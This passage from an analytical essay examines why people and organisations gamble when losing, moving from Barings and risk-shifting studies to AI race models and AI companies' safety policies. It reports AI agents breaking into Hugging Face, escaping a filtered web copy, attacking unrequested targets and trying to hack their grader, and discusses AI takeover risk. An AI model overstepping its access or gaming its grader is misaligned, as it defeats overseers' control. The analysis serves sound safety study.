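People often call this doubling, after a gambler's system for winning back losses. Suppose a trader with a hidden loss of £23 million stakes another £23 million at even odds. Winning erases the loss, and losing doubles it to £46 million, which becomes the next stake, and so on. A trader who can do this up to five times has a 31 in 32 chance of getting back to zero. Otherwise, the hidden loss reaches £736 million. Because the bets are fair, the small chance of catastrophe for the bank exactly balances the trader's near-certain rescue.

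Leeson's real trades were messier than this, and some of his buying may have been an attempt to rescue his options by pushing the index up. But five doublings of his loss at the end of 1993 would have brought him close to the £827 million. The arithmetic also suggests that known rogue traders are a misleading sample, because nobody opens an inquiry into a trader who secretly lost £23 million and won it back. Doubling may therefore be more common, and succeed more often, than it appears from the famous cases.

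Leeson's personal penalty stopped growing long before Barings' losses did. Hiding a loss of £23 million would already have ended his career and might have sent him to prison. The final loss was £827 million, and he was sentenced to six and a half years. While the losses stayed hidden, he was also in line for a £450,000 bonus for 1994, the year he lost £185 million.

The inquiry blamed Leeson for deceiving the bank, and his managers for neglecting the most basic controls. Leeson ran both the trading desk and the office that recorded its trades. In 1994, internal auditors had recommended separating the two jobs, but Barings did not. By the end, the bank had sent £742 million to Singapore, more than its own capital, to support a business its managers believed was highly profitable and almost free of risk. Their bonuses rose with his reported profits, so they had little reason to doubt him. Unlike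 those managers, a president might want to know the truth, but would repeat Barings's mistake by letting the same AI system fly the drones and report on the battle.

### Firms that become more careful

Limited liability does not always lead to gambling, and many ordinary companies near bankruptcy take less risk. Gilje (2015), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied 184 American oil and gas companies between 1997 and 2010. These companies must report spending on exploratory wells separately from spending on development wells in proven fields. Exploratory wells failed 26% of the time, compared with 4% for development wells. A successful exploratory well can transform a small company within months, so a desperate gamble might work in this industry.

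The average company put about 32% of its investment into exploration. That share was about a fifth lower in the years when companies were most heavily in debt, and it also fell in the years before a bankruptcy.

Debt might not be the cause, since lenders may lend more to companies that already plan to be careful. To check this, Gilje used the sudden falls in energy prices in 1998 and 2008. Companies with similar debts suffered very differently, depending on their mix of oil and gas. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% in the group that suffered most, and from 4% to 18% in the comparison group. The companies that had come closer to ruin cut their risky drilling relative to the others.

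Joshua Rauh similarly found in 2009 that companies with weak credit ratings and underfunded pensions put more of their pension money into safe assets such as government bonds, while stronger companies bought more shares. This is particularly hard to reconcile with the theory of risk-shifting, because a federal insurer covers much of the loss when an American company fails and cannot pay its pensions. An earlier study of 31 distressed firms, by Gregor Andrade and Steven Kaplan, found no unusually risky investments. But Assaf Eisdorfer found in 2008 that distressed firms invested more when the future was more uncertain, as the theory predicts.

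Berg and Heider surveyed this literature and found that in roughly a third of the papers more debt goes with more risk, in another third it goes with less, and in the rest risk first falls and then rises as debt grows. Their own data from America and Europe show this last pattern, with firms with moderate debt taking about half as much risk as those with very high or very low debt.

They explain it by extending their earlier example. Suppose the owner has 30, borrows 70, and can choose a safe project that returns 100 or a risky one that returns 80 or 120 with equal probability. If the risky project succeeds, the owner has 50. If it fails, the owner has 10 and must borrow 70 again, as in the first example, where expensive loans reduced the owner's 10 to 5. The risky project is therefore worth only 27.5, compared with 30 for the safe one, so the owner chooses the safe project to keep access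 to cheap loans. An owner who has already lost that access doesn't have this reason to be cautious.

The idea resembles the desperation threshold, where people slightly above ruin are the most careful. It fits the oil companies less well, because they became more careful even as bankruptcy approached. Gilje found the largest cuts in exploration at firms with short-term debt, bank loans and strict loan conditions. None of the banks had forbidden exploration, but a company that must soon renew its loan has good reason to avoid alarming its bank.

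Managers also have careers to protect. An oil executive whose company goes bankrupt after a cautious final year can find another job, but one who bet everything on a dry well may not. So a firm can face ruin while the people who run it do not. Leeson was in the opposite position, because being caught would have ruined him while Barings was still solvent.

### Which restraints survive in a besieged capital

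The president, like the owner of a stock thrift, keeps the winnings and leaves most of the losses to other people. Unlike the oil executive, the president has no future career to protect, unless someone credibly offers exile.

A government at war depends on its foreign backers much as a borrower depends on a bank that makes short-term loans. The backers send weapons and money month by month and can stop, and they would have as much reason as anyone to fear an AI takeover. But the threat to stop works only while the president needs the next shipment and expects it to arrive. In the last three weeks, the backers may already have given up, and an AI that can win the war would make their help unnecessary.

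No supervisor can close a government the way regulators can close a bank. The officers and engineers who hold the passwords come closest to having that power. Splitting the passwords among several people would apply the separation of duties that Barings neglected, but a desperate president has a strong reason to undo it.

In one respect, the president is less able to gamble than the thrift owners were. Insured depositors kept funding insolvent thrifts, whereas a collapsing government usually runs out of money and soldiers. This shortage limits most last-minute gambles, such as a surprise offensive. It does little to prevent the president from enlisting an AI, because that mainly requires handing over control of things the army already has.

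The financial cases are good evidence that people will risk enormous losses to others for a small chance of rescue when nobody stops them. But none of the bets could have ended in anything like an AI takeover, so the cases cannot show whether the same people would hesitate if a bet might bring something they feared more than failure.

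## Race models and an experiment on competitors who fall behind

A technology race can offer a bet that the bankers never faced. A state or company that is behind in AI (a laggard) can deploy a powerful system before anyone knows whether it is safe. If the system works, the laggard may win the race. If it fails, the result could be an AI takeover, which most competitors would consider worse than losing. Deploying such a system is one way of enlisting an untrusted AI.

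### When a rival's victory counts as ruin

A country can usually recover from losing a technology race, as the United States did after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. The case for treating AI differently often assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, two assumptions that Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine in *The Manhattan Trap*. If both are true, a state whose rival builds superintelligence first may never be able to defend itself again. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes a blunt version of this view, "They win and you lose", before arguing against it.

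Katzke and Futerman think the same two assumptions make racing a mistake. A state that puts survival first should also fear a great-power war and losing control of its own AI, and a race makes both more likely.

The assumptions are also open to doubt. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces could survive even a superintelligence, the loser would keep its deterrent. A state can also lose a race without ruining its leaders. A president whose country comes second in AI would probably still retire on a pension, like the oil executive whose company fails after a cautious final year. Race models leave this out because they treat each state as a single decision-maker.

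How bad it is to lose also depends on who wins. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, doubt that Britain would cut corners to catch up with an American weapon, but think Russia might. They call the difference enmity and give it a number, *e*, between 0 and 1. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e*, and a disaster that harms both sides is worth −1. On the scale used for the president, where victory is 1 and ordinary defeat is 0, this makes

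*k* = (1 − *e*) / *e*

As *e* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.9, *k* falls from 4 to 1 to about 0.1. Intense rivalry can therefore lower *k* for a state, as the threat of the firing squad does for the president.

Stafford and colleagues begin with a case from 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but some of his colleagues worried about the possibility until the first test in July 1945. They had started work partly because they feared Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so fear of losing that race cannot explain why they went ahead.

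### Which laggards gamble

Most later race models build on "Racing to the precipice" by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which first appeared in 2013. In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety work to do. More safety work makes a disaster less likely if that team wins, but slows the team down. The danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It can also grow when teams know more about each other's progress, since a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to skimp on safety. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) call this work foundational but note that it leaves out why countries invest in the race at all.

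In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states each have a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up in every period. A state can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. Deploying at its own level is the riskiest choice, while deploying one level lower is safer but less likely to win. A state that reaches level 3 can win without risk.

Suppose the laggard expects to lose unless it acts now. Its crude system has a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise the leader wins. By the president's rule, the laggard should gamble if *k* is below 0.30 / 0.10 = 3, or equivalently if *e* is above 0.25. If the system has only a 2% chance of winning and the same 10% chance of disaster, *k* must be below 0.2 and *e* above 0.83. The full model also gives the laggard a chance to catch up, which is a reason to wait, but the pattern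 is the same. The laggard gambles when enmity is high and its technology is good enough to have a real chance of winning, and otherwise it holds back.

Stafford and colleagues compare competitors who fall behind to runners near the end of a race. Runners far behind give up, while those a little closer know they could win, but only by cutting a corner. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the race can become safer if the laggard catches up. At level 1 the laggard has only the risky version to deploy, but at level 2 it can deploy the same capability with a better understanding of how to use it.

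Safety work can also backfire in this model, as it did with the doomed leader who accepted a safer AI. In one example with *e* at 0.3, both states always deploy the riskiest version they can if that version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make the race more dangerous.

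Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give two states a simpler choice, to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Roussel and colleagues chose this figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, so a larger *W* makes losing worse. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*.

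They describe four "strategic worlds". The table shows where each one falls under their formulas when the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1) and both states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. In the last column, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| World | What the states do | Evenly matched | Clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
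| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Never | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

In Subversion the laggard is in much the same position as the president. Suppose *C* is 2. If both states pause, the laggard has an 11.9% chance of winning. If it races alone, it has a 32.1% chance of winning safely and a 5.66% chance of catastrophe. These correspond to the president's *s*, *g* and *t*, so the break-even value of *k* is (0.321 − 0.119) / 0.0566, or about 3.6, which is where Subversion ends in the table. The frontrunner pauses because it has more to lose. If it raced too, its chance of a safe win would rise from 62% to 75%, but the chance of catastrophe would rise from under 6% to 15%.

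The laggard is more willing to pause when defeat is less ruinous. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.5, so that the loser gets half of what the winner gets, the laggard pauses once *C* exceeds about 1.3.

The two models differ on laggards with almost no chance of winning. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, such a state can raise its chance of winning from 0.7% to 2.9% by racing, and it does so unless *C* is above about 4.1. It is slightly more willing to race than the stronger laggard was, because only the winner can cause a catastrophe and an attempt that will probably fail therefore carries almost no risk. Stafford and colleagues assume that a crude system can cause a disaster even when it has little chance of winning.

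Either could be true of AI. A system too weak to beat the leader's defences might also be too weak to take control of anything, or it might lose the contest and still copy itself to places where nobody could remove it. In both models, the danger comes mainly from a laggard that is close enough to win. One with almost no chance adds little danger, either because it stays out or because its attempt hardly ever succeeds.

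### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two sides are near the end of a race and either could deploy its AI. Deploying costs *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and the side that deployed it wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side *D*. If the loser gets nothing, the two options are worth

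deploying: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. A side should deploy whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being safe, and the decision-maker values the prize at 100, the act of deploying at −10 and a catastrophe at −500. Deploying is worth 60 − 200 − 10 = −150, and letting the rival deploy is worth −200. Both are terrible, but deploying is better by 50. If the decision-maker values a catastrophe at −5,000 instead, the totals are −1,950 and −2,000, and deploying is still better by 50.

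Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a side expects to lose by deploying but would still rather deploy than let its rival do so. In this example, the region runs from a prize of about 17 to 350. With the larger catastrophe, it extends to 3,350. Making the catastrophe larger doesn't slow the race, but it puts more races in the region where a side deploys at an expected loss.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire can expect to survive. Only attacking makes the catastrophe likely, so a larger catastrophe is a stronger deterrent.

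#### When the cancellation fails

The president's decision rule shows what the cancellation needs. So far, refusing the AI has carried no risk of takeover. In a race, someone else may deploy a dangerous AI anyway. If *u* is the chance of a takeover when the leader refuses, enlisting is worth *g* − *tk* and refusing is worth *s* − *uk*. Enlisting then pays when

*g* − *s* > (*t* − *u*)*k*

If *t* and *u* are equal, *k* drops out and only the chance of winning matters, which is Tan's result. If refusing lowers the risk even slightly, *k* matters again, and a large enough *k* always rules out the gamble.

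The next table uses the numbers from Tan's example to test this. In every row, if this side deploys now, its AI has a 60% chance of being safe. If neither side deploys, both get 0.

| What happens if this side holds back | *D* = 500: deploy | *D* = 500: hold back | *D* = 5,000: deploy | *D* = 5,000: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival deploys an AI that is 60% likely to be safe | **−150** | −200 | **−1,950** | −2,000 |
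| The rival deploys one that is 65% likely to be safe | **−150** | −175 | −1,950 | **−1,750** |
| The rival tests for longer and deploys one that is 90% likely to be safe | −150 | **−50** | −1,950 | **−500** |
| The rival has a 30% chance of holding back too, and otherwise deploys one that is 60% likely to be safe | −150 | **−140** | −1,950 | **−1,400** |

The cancellation occurs only in the first row. In the second, the rival's AI is just five percentage points safer, but holding back is the better choice if the catastrophe is the larger one. In the last two rows, holding back is better even with the smaller catastrophe.

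Tan's equations allow for this. When the two sides' chances of a safe AI differ, *D* returns to the comparison, multiplied by the difference. If a side believes its own AI is safer than its rival's, a larger catastrophe gives it a stronger reason to deploy first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". If both sides believe their own AI is safer, both will hurry, though at least one must be wrong. By the same equation, a side that knows its own AI is the more dangerous one has less reason to deploy first when the catastrophe would be larger.

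A competitor that has fallen behind is often in that position, because it has to skip testing to win. The cancellation is therefore least convincing for such a competitor, unless it has persuaded itself that its rival is even more careless.

It might still affect the president. In the worked case with a 50% takeover risk, the break-even value of *k* was 0.36. If the rebels are about to enlist an AI of their own that carries a 40% risk, the break-even value rises to 0.18 / 0.10 = 1.8. A president with a *k* of 1, who would have refused before, would now accept.

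#### When restraint is stable

Abraham and colleagues find that the prospect of a large enough shared catastrophe can support restraint. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace people at most cognitive work) gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a less than even chance, *x*, of being first.

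A country that accelerates against a restrained rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.25, the gain is 20. If *c* is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than under mutual restraint. If *c* is 30, neither country benefits from accelerating first, so mutual restraint is stable.

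Mutual acceleration is also stable, however large *c* is. Once the rival has accelerated, both countries bear *c* anyway, and holding back only makes defeat more likely, so *c* cancels out as in Tan's model. Both models therefore favor accelerating against a rival who is certain to race, but they differ on whether a rival is certain to do so. A high *c* makes restraint possible, but each country still needs a way to verify that the other is holding back.

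Abraham and colleagues assume that one country accelerating is as dangerous as two, and they list this as a limitation. Suppose instead that the loss is 30 if one accelerates and 60 if both do. If its rival accelerates, a country gets 25 + 15 − 30 = 10 by holding back and 60 − 60 = 0 by accelerating. A country with these payoffs should hold back whatever its rival does.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the time before a race begins, and that once it starts, each side must assume the other will accelerate. A newer model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), casts doubt on this. In it, two firms are already racing and can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

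The disaster is fully shared, as in Tan's model, but here it does deter racing. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels they might race or pace themselves, and when the risk is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Each firm can see what its rival does and respond, so a pause by one can lead to a pause by the other. Secrecy weakens this effect, because a firm that can hide its progress may build a large lead before its rival notices.

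The laggard in their model also races, but it adds no risk while it is behind, because risk depends only on the most capable system. In the equilibrium where firms pace themselves, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research, while the laggard runs at full speed until it catches up. The model leaves out the possibility that a desperate laggard might deploy something cruder and more dangerous than what the leader has.

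Much therefore depends on how far one side's restraint reduces the total risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario with three AI labs. They pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months if they race, and in 69 months under the common rule that is best for the three together. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less than under the common rule. These figures come from an assumed scenario, but they describe a plausible middle case. One lab's restraint does some good, so the catastrophe does not cancel out of its decision completely, but the benefit may be too small to outweigh the fear of losing.

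### What people did when they fell behind

All these models assume that competitors calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. It paired 471 people recruited online as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split it.

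Each Unsafe choice added to that player's own risk of a setback, which would wipe out their earnings from the game. Players who lost the race faced no setback. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group, and a winner who had chosen it in half the rounds had half that chance.

The temptation to play Unsafe was strong even at the highest level of risk. Suppose a race ends after five rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and gets 50. A player who plays Unsafe once wins the full 100 but has an 18% chance of losing it, so the expected payoff is 82.

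Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%, and those who took more risks in the earlier test were no more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10% group later. Its members played Unsafe somewhat more often, but the difference was no longer significant in the main regressions.

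The finding in the paper's title comes from a search for other patterns after these predictions failed. In a regression covering 338 participants that controlled for each player's first move, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result was just significant (*p* = 0.048). The same regression without that control showed an increase of about 27%, which was not significant (*p* = 0.113).

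The pattern also depended on what the player had just done. After a player's own Unsafe move against a Safe rival, being further behind went with lower odds of choosing Unsafe again. In simpler regressions that ignored such combinations, players who were ahead leaned slightly towards Unsafe. That could be misleading, because Unsafe moves put players ahead, so people who like making them will tend to be in front. This might hide a real effect of falling behind. But an exploratory result that changes direction with the player's last move is weak support for the claim that players who fall behind gamble.

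The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In the same two regressions, players had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had just done so (*p* = 0.002 and 0.001). Tan's cancellation cannot explain this, because a rival's Unsafe move did not change a player's own risk of a setback. Players may have wanted to keep up, or to reciprocate, as people often do in repeated games like this one. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations proves causation.

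Earlier experiments on contests also support the idea. People often took more risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took nearly everything, although the results varied with the rules and the players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models follow more extreme policies than people do when they play this race game. A leader who asked such a model whether to gamble might therefore get more drastic advice than human advisers would give.

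The experiment's private risk differs greatly from an AI takeover, which would harm the winner, the loser and everyone outside the race. Stafford and colleagues found that their laggard behaves much the same when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, so a private risk does not make the experiment irrelevant. The rule that spared losers matters more, because a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe every time without risking anything, whereas a laggard whose AI takes over suffers along with everyone else. That rule should have made players who were behind especially reckless, yet the effect was small and unstable. But nobody in the game faced anything like ruin, since the worst outcome was missing a small payment.

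## AI companies that are failing or falling behind

Unlike the volunteers in that experiment, an AI company can lose billions of dollars or cease to exist. Only a failing company faces ruin, because it can't pay its debts. A company that is falling behind can pay them, but expects to lose the market to a better model.

When a company fails, shareholders lose what remained of their stake and lenders lose part of their loans. Staff lose their jobs and the value of their shares, though good AI researchers usually find new work quickly. When a company only falls behind, lenders are repaid and shareholders bear most of the loss. The public loses little in either case, unless the company first takes risks with safety and its AI causes a catastrophe.

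The people who run these companies are rarely in the president's position. Suppose a founder rates winning the race at 100, life as a rich former founder at 80 and an AI takeover at −20. Then *k* is 5, the same as for the leader who could retire, and this founder should refuse even a 5% takeover risk on the doomed leader's numbers. Limited liability keeps the company's lenders from taking the founder's house, but it doesn't protect the founder from an AI takeover.

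If the founder distrusts the competition and values a careless rival's victory at only 20, *k* falls to 0.5 and a 5% takeover risk becomes acceptable. Like the patriot, people who started a company because they thought others would build AI dangerously have a strong reason to treat defeat as a disaster, even if they would personally be rich and safe.

### What a gamble on safety would involve

A company in a hurry could test its models for less time, weaken its safeguards against misuse, or cut back on monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If that applied to everything a company ran, work that takes 40 weeks without monitoring would take 48 weeks with it. A company two months behind would have to skip monitoring for most of a year to catch up, so the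 time saved would not justify the risk on its own.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could win customers away from a leader that charges for access. It also can't be undone, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. Gan finds that the race would slow down if every lab published all its findings at once, since nobody could get ahead. A release by one lab that is behind does not have that effect.

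Giving AI agents wider authority in research comes closest to enlisting an untrusted AI. The agents might choose experiments, change training code and run jobs with little human review, and the company might catch up as a result. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If he is right, a company that is behind could gain far more from giving agents this authority than from shortening its tests. It could also grant the authority one permission at a time, without anyone ever making a decision as stark as the president's.

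### Safety promises that depend on competitors

Some companies have said in advance that a rival's behaviour might change their own. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics singled out this line at the time, according to Fortune (2025).

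OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The condition about overall risk makes more sense for misuse than for takeover. If criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model, a second unguarded model may add little danger. But a second misaligned system adds a separate threat. If each system has an independent 5% chance of taking over, the combined risk is 9.75%, so the rival's carelessness hardly excuses the second company.

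OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier, so the clause may not last.

Anthropic made a larger change in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February. It dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did, although it had always been free to rewrite the policy. The current version, 3.4 of 8 July, explains that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

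An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in different competitive positions. Most of it concerns "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
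| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless competitor is level or ahead | No specific commitment to delay |

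The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the other three. It describes the case in which a company would be most tempted to gamble. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix leaves out, so the policy allows a pause there but does not require one. Even the commitment in the top row may seldom apply, because leads are short and one company can rarely be sure what another is about to finish.

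Other parts of the policy are even less binding. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic says that the goals in its safety roadmap are "no hard commitments" and that missing them would reflect poorly on the company.

Both companies wrote these clauses while they were at or near the front, so desperation doesn't explain them. But the clauses make it easier to gamble later. A company that has promised to delay only while it leads can carry on after falling behind without publicly breaking its word, as it would have to if it had promised to delay whatever happens.

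A rule that applied to every company would remove the excuse. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. But Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. In Gan's illustrative scenario, forcing every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while a shared slower pace cuts it to about 4%.

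### Do companies in front take more care?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI development, grades companies on safety. In December 2025 the three companies with the best models got the three best grades, with a C+ each for Anthropic and OpenAI and a C for Google DeepMind. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai each got a D, and Alibaba got a D−.

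That is weak evidence that laggards take less care, because eight companies are a small sample and the index gives credit for publishing policies and test results, which some careful companies may not do. Fear of ruin is an especially poor explanation for the low grades. Meta and Alibaba received them while their main businesses were very profitable, so their owners were in no danger of losing everything.

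We also can't infer much from a good grade about how much danger a company creates, because the company with the best safeguards can still be the first to build something they can't handle. In November 2026 the same institute criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

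#### Three delays in 2026

The clearest examples of caution in 2026 came from companies at or near the front. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei's September essay describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring them.

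On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

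In November, although no incident had occurred, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to safety projects. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

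Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. The delay moves the company slightly away from the gamble of letting AI agents run the research.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway, in which case the pause would have set it back less. That explanation fits less well with the decision to move 100 people.

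These delays fit the idea that a company can more easily be cautious when it has a lead. A company with only five weeks of cash can't wait six weeks. The timing also fits, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the Anthropic announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

But leaders also meet new dangers first. A company whose agents can't break out of a test has no breakout to respond to, so a laggard may have had less reason to pause. OpenAI's pauses also came after its own controls had failed, so they show it repairing damage more than being unusually careful. Nor did leading end all disputes about its priorities. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026,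 *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The best test would follow one company as it gained and lost a lead, recording how long it tested each model and how much authority it gave its agents. Outsiders can see release dates and published reports, but companies make most of the relevant decisions internally, before release. If a company that had fallen behind halved its internal testing, its customers would probably notice only that the new model came out early.

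Some people think a careful company has to stay near the front. One commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argues that if you have an 80% chance of developing AI safely and anyone else has only a 60% chance, stopping alone is a bad bet. This is Tan's saviour premium, and several companies can each believe that it applies to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing also makes others race, and that a company can promote good practices from second place. Amodei concedes that his strategy works to some extent without a lead. A company has less reason to gamble for first place the more of its good influence it would keep in second.

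### What happens when the money runs out

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Families had sued it over the deaths of underage users. It had responded to this pressure by tightening its safeguards rather than gambling. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats, which meant giving up part of its audience, though this may have been more a legal necessity than a free choice.

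Deciding what to do with users' conversations was the difficult part of the bankruptcy. The company plans to pass user data to the platform's buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

Character.AI's case tells us little about AI takeover, because the company sold companionship and was not competing to build the most capable system. No gamble available to it could have won a race or given an AI lasting control. But the case does suggest that an untrusted AI could pass to someone less careful without any desperate founder deciding to gamble. If a frontier developer failed, its most valuable asset might be its model weights, and its creditors would want the highest price for them. A voluntary safety policy might not bind the buyer.

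Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development, failed more abruptly in May 2025, after a lender took $37 million from its accounts. A lender can stop an AI company's gamble within hours, whereas insured depositors kept funding insolvent thrifts. An AI company also needs large amounts of computing power to keep going.

### What makes the gamble less attractive

Many struggling AI companies have a way out that the president lacks. People at Inflection, a well-funded start-up that was struggling to compete, got a comfortable exit in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license the company's models.

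A rescue can discourage a failing lab from gambling on an unsafe model if it is available beforehand, but can encourage the gamble if it is expected only after a failure. Suppose the owners can sell the lab today for 8, or rush out an unsafe model that has a 10% chance of making the lab worth 60 and otherwise leaves it worthless. The gamble is worth 6 on average, so they sell. If they expect the government to pay them 3 should the gamble fail, its average value rises to 8.7 and they release the model.

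Staff can also resist. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of particular safety practices, and rivals became more interested in those practices when they heard why candidates had turned down their job offers. Anthropic's policy requires it to show full risk reports to at least 200 employees and lets staff report violations anonymously. These restraints may weaken in a failing company, because the people who care most about safety may be the first to leave.

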